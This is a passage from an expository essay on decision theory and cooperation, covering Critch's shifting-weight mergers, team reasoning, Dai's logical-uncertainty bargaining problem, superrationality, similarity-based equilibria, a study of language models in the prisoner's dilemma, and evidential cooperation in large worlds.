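Suppose the players start with equal weights, and player 1 gives some event a probability of 0.8 while player 2 gives it 0.2. If the event occurs, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Only their ratio matters, so we can rescale them to 0.8 and 0.2. If a second event then occurs to which the players again gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. If the first event does not occur, the rescaled weights are 0.2 and 0.8 instead. When the players have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

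The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as player 1 believes and player 1's goal is the right one to pursue. If it lands tails, the same is true of player 2. The best policy for an agent that cannot see the coin is the policy that maximises the weighted sum. The agent treats each observation as evidence about how the coin landed, and updating by Bayes' rule gives the shifting weights.

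Critch's example involves Alice, Bob and a robot that will find a cake and can give it whole to either of them or cut it in half for them to share. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 if it cuts the cake. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake whatever the colour, and if her weight is higher, it gives her the whole cake whatever the colour. If the weights shift and start out equal, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 when the robot sees red. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 27, cutting it 20 and giving it to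 Bob 3.

Alice and Bob both like this arrangement only because they disagree. If the cake looks red half the time, each averages 15, and both would have done better to share. Mongin and d'Aspremont's objection to unanimity has some force here, although neither Alice nor Bob can act on it without first doubting their own judgement. Critch assumes that each knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change their mind. If Alice thought that Bob had seen evidence she had not, she should want to learn it, perhaps by accepting a smaller weight in return. Critch leaves the terms of such a trade as an open problem.

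The robot acts like a UDT1.1 agent because it sticks to the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Bob may no longer favor that policy once the robot has seen red, since he now gets nothing. The merger works only if he can't take the robot back or if something else binds him to the agreement. Critch also notes that players may lie about their beliefs, or exaggerate what they could get without an agreement, to gain a larger weight. Pareto optimality excludes very little, because a machine that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is also Pareto optimal.

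### Asking what "we" should do

Some philosophers and economists argue that people can act as one agent without a machine or a contract, just by reasoning differently. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) describes several versions of this idea, called team reasoning. In ordinary game theory, each player asks "What should I do?", whereas a team reasoner asks "What should we do?" She works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part.

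The usual example is the game of Hi-Lo, which has the same form as Slepnev's game with the 100 and 200 dollar prizes. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses high | Player 2 chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses high | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses low | 0 | 1 |

Both choosing high and both choosing low are Nash equilibria, and high is the better choice for a player only if the other is more than one-third likely to choose it. Gold and Sugden argue that even perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational cannot deduce that they should choose high, even though it seems obvious that they should. Standard rationality only requires players to respond well to what they expect, and either expectation would come true if both held it. Team reasoners avoid the problem because they compare the four combinations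 of choices directly, and the best is for both to choose high.

People have little trouble with Hi-Lo in practice. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment with 56 students, 54 of whom chose high in each of two versions of the game. This doesn't show that the students reasoned as a team, because a student who thought the other player would choose at random would also choose high, for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0.5 in the version above. The prisoner's dilemma provides more interesting evidence, because cooperating is never the best reply to either choice by the other player. When people play it once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. Team reasoning could explain this, but so could altruism or confusion about the game.

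In the simplest version of the theory, a player needs four premises to conclude that she should do her part. The first is that she belongs to a group. The other three must be common knowledge in the group: all members identify with the group, which means that they think of it as a single agent with a single objective; they all want to maximise the same payoff function U; and one combination of actions is uniquely best according to U. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) In the prisoner's dilemma, these premises can lead a player to cooperate, while ordinary reasoning leads her to defect. Gold and Sugden see no contradiction, because the two arguments start from incompatible assumptions about who the agent is.

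Bacharach's version drops the assumption that everyone identifies with the group. Each player does so with probability ω, independently of the others, and those who don't will act for themselves. Members follow the rule that is best for the group given this uncertainty. Suppose the group values mutual cooperation at 1, mutual defection at 0 and an outcome in which only one player cooperates at −1, because it dislikes seeing anyone exploited. If members cooperate and everyone else defects, the expected value is

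ω² − 2ω(1 − ω) = 3ω² − 2ω.

This is positive only if ω is greater than 2/3, so with a smaller ω members should defect too. If the group adds the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a lopsided outcome is worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is better than mutual defection. Members should then cooperate however small ω is, even though most of them may be exploited.

Bacharach treated ω as a fact about human psychology. He thought that games of a certain kind tend to make people think in terms of "we", and that someone who finds herself thinking this way gets a sense of how likely others are to do the same. In Sugden's version, a player needs stronger assurance. She accepts the group's objective but acts on it only if she has reason to believe that the others accept it and reason as she does. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified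 it. The assurance might come from a public promise, or from long experience of a practice such as giving directions to strangers.

Each version assumes the group in its premises. Gold and Sugden acknowledge that the theory presupposes group agency and does not depend on any particular account of how it arises or what the group should aim at. Among the accounts they review, Margaret Gilbert holds that people form a group by publicly committing themselves to it. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes everyone, but admits that she has no argument that rationality requires it. For agents with different goals, the question is whether to form a group at all, and a premise that they have formed one cannot settle it. The payoff function U raises the same difficulty. In Hi-Lo, U is obvious because the players' payoffs are identical, but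 in the prisoner's dilemma the group again needs weights to compare one player's loss with the other's gain. A paperclip maximiser would adopt such a U only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

### A deal that depends on a digit of pi

Sometimes a paperclip maximiser could expect exactly that, but only if it ignores something it knows. Wei Dai described such a case in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). A paperclip maximiser wakes up and meets Omega, the usual name in these discussions for a powerful and reliable predictor. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi, used it to decide what kind of universe to make, and put one of two agents in charge:

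| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in control | Paperclip maximiser | Staples maximiser |
| What the universe can produce | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and agrees. A staples maximiser then arrives and asks it to hand over control. The staples maximiser argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other. The deal would have given the paperclip maximiser a one-half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a one-half chance of 10¹⁰, which is ten billion times better, and the staples maximiser would have gained just as much. But because the digit is odd, handing over control now means no paperclips at all.

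This problem would not arise if the two agents had merged with equal weights before they knew the digit. The merged agent would value a staple as much as a paperclip, so it would produce 10²⁰ staples if the digit was odd and 10²⁰ paperclips if it was even, and learning the digit would not change this plan. The dilemma is whether agents that never merged should act as if they had.

Dai saw a problem with each answer. If the paperclip maximiser should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, it is unclear why it should not also honour deals it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it should refuse, perhaps it should not have agreed to the deal even before it knew the digit. Dai also gave a more practical example, in which two people building an AI together negotiate over its goals. They could fix a weighted average of their utility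 functions now, but the weights will probably look wrong once they learn how efficiently the AI can serve each goal. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and let it work out the weights later.

Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, approached the problem through a simpler one called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, so a UDT agent pays.

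One way to get this result is for the agent to commit itself before the toss. Nesov pointed out that the agent may not have existed then, and that it would have had to plan for every situation in advance. He proposed instead that distinct agents coordinate in the present. In counterfactual mugging, one agent sees heads and the other sees tails. Each sets aside how the coin landed, which is the only thing they do not share. They then have the same knowledge and the same program, so they arrive at the same joint strategy, which is to pay if the coin landed tails. Each then restores what it set aside and carries out its part.

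This differs from an early commitment because the agents can use all the knowledge they now share, including things neither knew earlier. Nesov at first concluded that this settles Dai's problem in favour of refusing. The paperclip maximiser and the staples maximiser can both calculate the millionth digit of pi, so they don't need to ignore it. Given that the digit is odd, the staples maximiser has nothing to offer, and the paperclip maximiser should keep control.

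Dai asked what such an agent would do if Omega explained the arrangement and offered it the chance to change its own program before the agent had enough computing power to work out the digit. Becoming an agent that hands over control would seem right, because that replaces a one-half chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with a one-half chance of 10²⁰. A decision theory that recommends keeping control would therefore also recommend its own replacement. Dai couldn't see what was wrong with this reasoning, and if nothing was, Nesov's answer was incomplete.

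Nesov then redescribed the problem as a game between two players, one of whom wins the "logical lottery" while the other loses. The winner can take 10¹⁰ for itself or give the loser 10²⁰. While neither player knows whether it has won, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both do better if they agree to cooperate. Once they know, the winner has no reason to give the loser anything. Learning the digit therefore makes the players' prospects worse whatever the digit is, which Nesov thought could not be right.

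He suggested that there might be four agents to coordinate: the winner and loser in the world where the digit is odd, and another pair in the impossible world where it is even. The second pair would believe the digit was different, so the four agents would no longer share a belief about it. They would have to set the digit aside, and their joint strategy would be to hand over control. Whether the digit counts as shared depends on whether agents in an impossible world belong to the group. With a coin toss, it is easier to include the agent that saw the other result, because that result could have happened. Nesov changed his mind more than once and ended by saying that he was confused. Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

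Another participant argued that about half of all such digits are even, so an agent that always hands over control will do better across many problems of this kind. Nesov answered that this changes the problem, because the best policy for dividing all the pies together need not be the best for a single pie. He would cooperate only to the extent that the case can't be isolated from others like it. Dai's post does not specify whether the staples maximiser would have handed over control in the other case. One reader thought the post implied that it would have, since there would be no point in trading with an unknown program.

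*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 forum post, reports an attempt to solve a single-agent version of the problem (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. An agent that can't calculate the digit should agree to pay, while one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 should seemingly refuse. But if the first agent could write the second one's program, it would program the second to pay. The post proposes that the more capable agent should inherit a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that reflects what its creator could not calculate. The agent would use this prior to decide whether to pay, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit first.

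To build such a prior, the post assigns weights to several mathematical theories, including false ones such as ordinary arithmetic plus the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even. A program samples random proofs in these theories to estimate how much utility each course of action would produce. The post claims to solve its own version of the problem, "given a suitable prior". But someone must still decide which facts the prior should leave open, which was Dai's original question. Two agents with different creators would also need to inherit sufficiently similar priors, and the construction doesn't ensure that they do.

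### One agent as a coalition

A reader of Dai's post suggested that the problem also applies to a person whose own values conflict. The person's selves could merge into one agent with a weighted average of their goals, but perhaps the selves should stay separate until they know more. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has proposed that every agent is a coalition of smaller agents, which have their own goals and may themselves be coalitions. He hopes that one theory could then describe parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

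Ngo argues that Harsanyi's weighted sum is a poor model of how such a coalition would form. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose goal the agent will serve, but the loser would then have a strong motive to break the agreement. Alice and Bob could also lie about their utilities when they negotiate the weights.

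Ngo therefore expects agents to agree on a decision-making procedure that gives each a reason to be honest and keep taking part. "I cut, you choose" is a simple example. He suggests that the parts of a single mind might settle their beliefs through something like a prediction market, bid against one another for control over actions, and vote on values. He cites Critch's result in support, since Critch's players in effect bet their influence on their predictions. Ngo describes the whole theory as vague and tentative.

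Readers objected that a coalition of this kind would waste opportunities. If its procedure does not lead to a Pareto optimal result, some other merger would be better for everyone, and the Pareto optimal mergers are those that maximise a weighted sum, with a coin toss to settle ties. One reader added that Alice and Bob should be happy with an agent that gives all the cake to whoever is easier to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, both can expect more cake than from dividing their resources equally. Ngo agreed that this holds under ideal conditions, but replied that in practice it would encourage each of them to exaggerate how hard they are to supply, and to abandon the deal on learning that they would get no more cake.

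The disagreement is largely about how much the parties can foresee and enforce. A weighted sum of their utilities is hard to improve on if they know each other's utilities, can anticipate every situation and cannot back out. Without those conditions, a procedure that sacrifices some efficiency may be the only agreement that lasts. If Ngo is right that individual agents are coalitions too, even a single agent's choice of policy depends on a bargain among its parts, and UDT1.1 applies only after they have reached that bargain.

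## Cooperation between agents that reason alike

A merger needs a contract or a shared machine to hold the parties to it. Agents that reason in the same way may be able to cooperate without either, even if they never exchange a message or see each other's code. Each relies only on its own decision being evidence about what the other will decide. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, even when the agents are exact copies.

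### Exact copies

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two selfish copies of an agent play a single round, each knowing that the other is identical. A CDT agent defects, as it would against anyone, and its copy does the same, so each gets 0. An EDT agent cooperates because it reasons that its copy will have made the same choice, so it expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. An FDT agent also cooperates, because both copies run the same function, which returns the same answer each time.

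In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument to people who are not copies and called the result superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without consulting one another. Each C adds 2 dollars to the payoff of every other participant, and each D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Each participant gets 19 × 2 = 38 dollars if everyone replies C, but only 5 dollars if everyone replies D. Someone who replies D while the other nineteen reply C gets 43 dollars. Whatever the others do, a participant gets 5 dollars more by replying D than by replying C.

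In one version of the game, the letter adds that all twenty participants were chosen for their rationality. Hofstadter argues that rational people will all find the same answer, so the rational answer must be the one that is best when everybody gives it. This assumes that the participants agree on what rationality requires. Twenty convinced causal decision theorists would also all answer D, and each would think that the others had reasoned correctly. In Oesterheld's other version, the letter says only that the participants think alike about strange problems of this kind. A participant then needs only to believe that the others will probably make the same choice she does, and they don't all have to share a theory of rationality.

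Causal theorists object that this is managing the news, since nothing a player does will change the copy's choice. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking might be good news about the lesion but would not remove it, so someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop.

Defenders of EDT reply that the two cases differ. The lesion presumably works by producing a desire to smoke, which a smoker can notice before she decides. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The copy's choice depends on the same reasoning that the player is still going through, and the player cannot infer from an early inclination to defect where that reasoning will end. The argument for defecting also relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Two runs of one program cannot produce (2, −1), so the only possible results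 are (1, 1) and (0, 0).

The philosopher Arif Ahmed constructed a bet that raises the same issue without a second player. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the bettor to take bet 2. Bet 1 wins 10 dollars if P is true and loses 1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins 1 dollar if P is true and loses 10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by 9 dollars either way, and nobody can change the past, so a CDT agent should apparently take it. But P is false for anyone who takes bet 1, so they lose a dollar, while anyone who takes bet 2 wins one. Some causal theorists have amended their theory to deal with this case, and others question whether it is a real decision problem.

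### Near-copies

Exact copies are rare, since even two AI agents built on the same language model may have different instructions or run in different software. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability r. Cooperating then yields 1 with probability r and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2r − 1. Defecting yields 0 with probability r and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 − 2r. Cooperating is better when r is greater than 3/4. An EDT agent therefore cooperates with a partner who matches its choice 80 per cent of the time (0.6 against 0.4) and defects against one who matches it 70 per cent of the time (0.4 against 0.6).

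An EDT agent cooperates only if its own choice is strong enough evidence of what the other player will do. Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and y the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoff is 2x − 1 for cooperating and 2y for defecting, so an EDT agent cooperates only if x − y is greater than 1/2. If the other player cooperates 95 per cent of the time whatever the agent does, then x = y and an EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

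With more players, a weaker correlation is enough. In the donation game, sending a C costs a player 5 dollars, but it is evidence about what nineteen other people will do, each of whom can give her 2 dollars. She should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that each of them cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld nevertheless thinks superrationality makes little difference to dealings between people on Earth. They usually have other evidence about one another, such as past behaviour, so their own decisions add less evidence.

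### Counterfactuals or conditional probabilities

Near-copies are harder for FDT and some versions of UDT to handle. UDT1.1 rates each policy by what happens if the algorithm follows it, and this "if" has two readings. On the counterfactual reading, the agent imagines changing its algorithm's output and works out what else would change. On the conditional reading, it considers the probability of each history given that the algorithm follows the policy. Both readings lead to cooperation between exact copies.

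Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and they will do so in different ways. One might estimate expected utilities from a thousand random samples and another from a million, so strictly speaking they run different algorithms. When the first agent imagines a change in its own algorithm's output, it treats the second agent's choice as fixed, and so it defects. The second does the same. On the counterfactual reading, even the slightest difference between two programs can prevent them from cooperating.

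On the conditional reading, cooperation can still be rational despite such differences. Suppose each agent correctly identifies the ideal theory's recommendation with probability 0.9, their errors are independent, and neither knows in advance whether the recommendation is to cooperate or defect. They make the same choice if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This is more than 3/4, so both should cooperate. If each is right with probability only 0.8, they match with probability 0.68 and should defect. They should cooperate only if each is right with a probability above about 0.85.

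Defenders of the counterfactual reading can argue that two agents might compute the ideal answer exactly in easy problems, perhaps including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. The agents would then share a function in the easy problems. Or an agent might represent two similar programs as one function, since its model of the world is a practical tool and the agent can group programs in whatever way is useful. But it would then need a rule for when two programs are similar enough, and FDT doesn't supply one. The conditional reading avoids that problem, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because two agents whose designers started from different principles may not be correlated strongly enough.

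### Agents that are unsure which program they run

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the conditional approach into a full theory of learning agents. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, treats its own policy as separate, and learns only from what it observes. The paper's embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, which include its own behaviour as well as its environment. Since it does not know which universe it is in, it also does not know which policy it is running.

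When the embedded agent considers an action a after a history h, it updates its beliefs as though it had already seen itself take that action. The weight w of each universe λ becomes

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a | h) is the agent's overall probability of taking it. The agent then uses the new weights to predict what will follow.

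For example, suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that the other player in the prisoner's dilemma is a copy, and thinks that two copies are equally likely to cooperate or defect together. If the other player is not a copy, it considers all four outcomes equally likely. Its prior weights are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

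When the agent considers cooperating, it discards the bottom row and rescales the top row to 0.9 and 0.1, so it expects a payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When it considers defecting, it gives the other player a 0.1 chance of cooperating and expects 0.2. It cooperates because 0.8 is higher. A standard agent learns nothing about the other player from its own action, so it gives the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating in either case. It expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects.

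An FDT agent must work out what would follow if a program returned something it does not return, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of how to do this. The embedded agent avoids the problem because it is uncertain whether the policy it is running cooperates or defects. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. They leave FDT aside because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and is not closely related to the predictive models in current AI systems. Their agents follow a form of EDT, so causal decision theorists will raise their usual objections to EDT.

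In the example, the agent starts with the belief that the other player is probably a copy. Meulemans and colleagues give a reason for an agent to expect such similarity without being told of it. They measure similarity by how much information an agent's policy carries about its environment, including any other agents there. In the example, this is about 0.53 bits. If the measure is zero, the embedded agent behaves like a standard one. They prove that it is always positive for an agent that gives simpler universes a higher prior probability, because a universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with two unrelated agents. But a positive value is not enough for cooperation. If the players in the example matched only 70 per cent of the time, the measure would be about 0.12 bits, and an EDT agent would defect.

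The agent's predictions become accurate if its hypotheses include the true universe. This is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents that make predictions about it. Adding one agent's policy to another's list of hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy, which must then be added to the first agent's list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress using reflective oracles and a similar device of their own. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

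### What correlated beliefs allow

The test for a Nash equilibrium does not account for the correlations that EDT agents rely on. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a different concept, the dependency equilibrium, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends it to players who are uncertain about each other. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions in which every action that a player might take has the highest expected utility available to that player, when the expected utility of each action is calculated conditional on taking it. Conditional probabilities are undefined for an action with probability zero, so the definition gives each such action a tiny probability that shrinks towards zero.

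Mutual cooperation passes this test. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that both players cooperate, a 0.01 probability that both defect, and almost no chance that only one cooperates. A player's expected payoff is then about 1 given that she cooperates and about 0 given that she defects. This stays true as the probability of mutual defection approaches 0.

Mutual defection also passes if each player believes that the other would still defect in the unlikely event that she herself cooperated. So does a distribution in which both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two outcomes where only one player cooperates has probability 1/8. The players then choose the same action three-quarters of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whichever action she takes.

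Unequal agreements are also possible. Spohn proved that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for the players can be a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein generalises this result. Let the players choose their probabilities of cooperating, p and q, and suppose both are practically certain that p = 1 and q = 0.6. Player 1 gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and player 2 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If each also believes that choosing any other number would mean the other player had chosen 0, neither can expect more than 0 from changing. Similar beliefs would support nearly the whole line of agreements with payoffs from (0, 1.5) to (1.5, 0). Correlated reasoning thus makes cooperation possible, but the players still need a way to choose among the agreements.

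Meulemans and colleagues drew on Spohn's idea to define an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about how other agents' actions correlate with its own. They prove that their agents come close to such an equilibrium if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. Even then, experience corrects an agent's beliefs only about what actually happens, so it could keep defecting because of a mistaken belief about what its cooperation would have indicated about the others' actions.

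### Policies that observe how similar they are

One way to avoid the dispute over EDT is to ask what policies people would want to give their agents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models two people, called principals, who each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that indicates how much the two policies differ, perhaps with random error. Submitting a different policy changes the number the other policy receives, so even principals who accept CDT have a causal reason to care about similarity.

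In their main example, a policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which each policy draws separately. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose principal 1 lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, and the other policy only if its error is at most 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, she saves 0.2 by cooperating less often and loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 because the other policy also cooperates less often, so she gains nothing. If cooperation gave the other player 3 instead of 2, she would still save 0.2 but lose 0.3, so lowering the threshold would leave her worse off.

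Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the principals. Any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, though most of these pairs produce only partial cooperation. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is an equilibrium too, and the policies then always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium for some measure of difference. The measure can be as crude as a signal that is 0 if both principals submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, with each policy punishing the other player when the signal is 1. In our game, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates only two-thirds of the time.

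Such a measure is hardly a measure of similarity, since it can show a difference between a policy and an exact copy of it. A second theorem excludes such measures by assuming that a policy never looks more similar to another policy than to its own copy. It also assumes that the measure treats both players alike and that a large difference reveals little about what the other policy will do. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be the sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, as in our prisoner's dilemma. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The main idea of the proof is that a principal who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The theorem would not apply if one player's cooperation were worth much more than the other's, because the game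 would not be symmetric.

To test whether learning agents can reach such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to learn. Each player gets −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under mutual defection. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar policies benefits a network if the other network does it too, but a random network almost never does.

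Another 28 runs began by training each network to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as it grew. Of these runs, 26 led to a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The two players' payoffs usually differed by very little, as the second theorem would suggest. However, the networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage and less once they began to adjust to each other. Training against random opponents also prepares networks poorly for trained opponents that defect.

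### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to such information without special training. They told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they gave a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated from somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent upwards. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, and never at the highest scores. Each of these rates comes from only ten trials.

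The models' written reasoning helps to explain the results. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as a CDT agent would. Other models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, which in our game makes cooperating worthwhile when the score is above 50 per cent. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which gives the threshold of 75 per cent derived above.

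Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept from this kind of reasoning. All players start with the same strategy, and a player who considers switching expects each other player to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise her expected payoff. When b is 0, this is the usual test for a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players must be using the strategy that is best for them when everyone uses it. In our game, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if b is above 1/2. For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Kundu and colleagues present the concept as a description of how models behave and do not try to settle whether rational agents should reason this way.

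A score is good evidence only if it measures something relevant to the decision, so an EDT agent with accurate beliefs would ignore one that came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. When the researchers told five models that the score came from such a comparison, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as meaningless. Even these two cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to others after reading the others' explanations, even on a test of expert knowledge where their answers often differed. Much of the models' cooperation may therefore be a response to the word "similar".

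### Agents with different goals

The participants in Hofstadter's game have different goals, since each cares only about her own bank balance. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to agents with different values who can never meet. He argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many distant civilisations, and that some of their members think about decisions much as people here do. Suppose an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little remains. She can reduce it by one unit, or she can create something worth 100 units to those who value art and science. Far away, an art lover whose world is full of both art and suffering faces a similar choice in reverse. If they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too, and both do better than if each pursued only her own goal. This idea is now called evidential cooperation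 in large worlds.

Cooperation between agents that reason alike requires a correlation between agents whose values differ, because agents with the same values would serve each other's goals anyway. An agent may have reason to help others who cannot help it, if its decision is evidence that a third group, which it cannot help, will act in its favour. Cooperation is therefore possible even when no two agents can help each other.

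Treutlein models the situation as a bargaining problem with many players, each in a separate universe. A player's type consists of its values and its circumstances. Let u(t′, t) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) the probability that a player of type t gives to another player being of type t′. If utilities from different universes simply add up, the expected utility of type t with n players is

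u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′, including t itself. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, and almost everything depends on what the other players do.

Suppose there are only two types of player, and let p be the probability that a player elsewhere is of the other type. Suppose also that helping sets a player's own goal back by 1 and advances the other type's goal by 2. If everyone helps, an agent's goal gains 2 from each player of the other type and loses 1 from each player of its own type, for an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 per player. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if p is greater than 1/3. An agent that thinks a quarter of the others are of the other type should not take part, even if everyone's decisions are perfectly correlated.

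The players also have to decide how far to serve each other's goals. Treutlein shows that they can reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, as if they had merged in the way Harsanyi's theorem describes. For example, suppose each of two agents can produce either 4 units for its own goal or 3 for the other's. If both give the two goals equal weight, each works for its own goal, and each goal receives 4 units. If each gives a weight of 0.7 to the other's goal and 0.3 to its own, each works for the other, because 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 is more than 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and each goal receives only 3 units.

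Agents who cannot communicate must therefore arrive at the same weights independently. Oesterheld discussed rescaling everyone's utilities to a common standard and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated, so they would have no reason to take part. He suggests that the agents might instead settle on the well-known Nash bargaining solution because it stands out from the alternatives.

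Nobody negotiates in this setting, so it is unclear what failing to cooperate would mean. The disagreement point, which is the outcome if cooperation fails, could be a Nash equilibrium or the result of threats that each side might have made. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium in both cases, but that with threats its outcome can be worse than a Nash equilibrium. Groups may also break away from the common agreement if they can do better by cooperating only among themselves. If two players benefit each other at the expense of a third, the third may end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, every agreement that improves on the Nash equilibrium for all players gives some group a reason to leave. Each agent would then have to guess which group to join as well as which weights to use.

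### Defectors among the cooperators

Wei Dai has raised a different problem. In his example, a large population of agents cooperate because they reason alike, until a mutation turns one of them into a CDT agent. Everyone knows this has happened, but not which agent it is. The agents then meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator still expects to meet another cooperator, so it cooperates and earns almost exactly 1. The CDT agent defects against a cooperator and earns 2.

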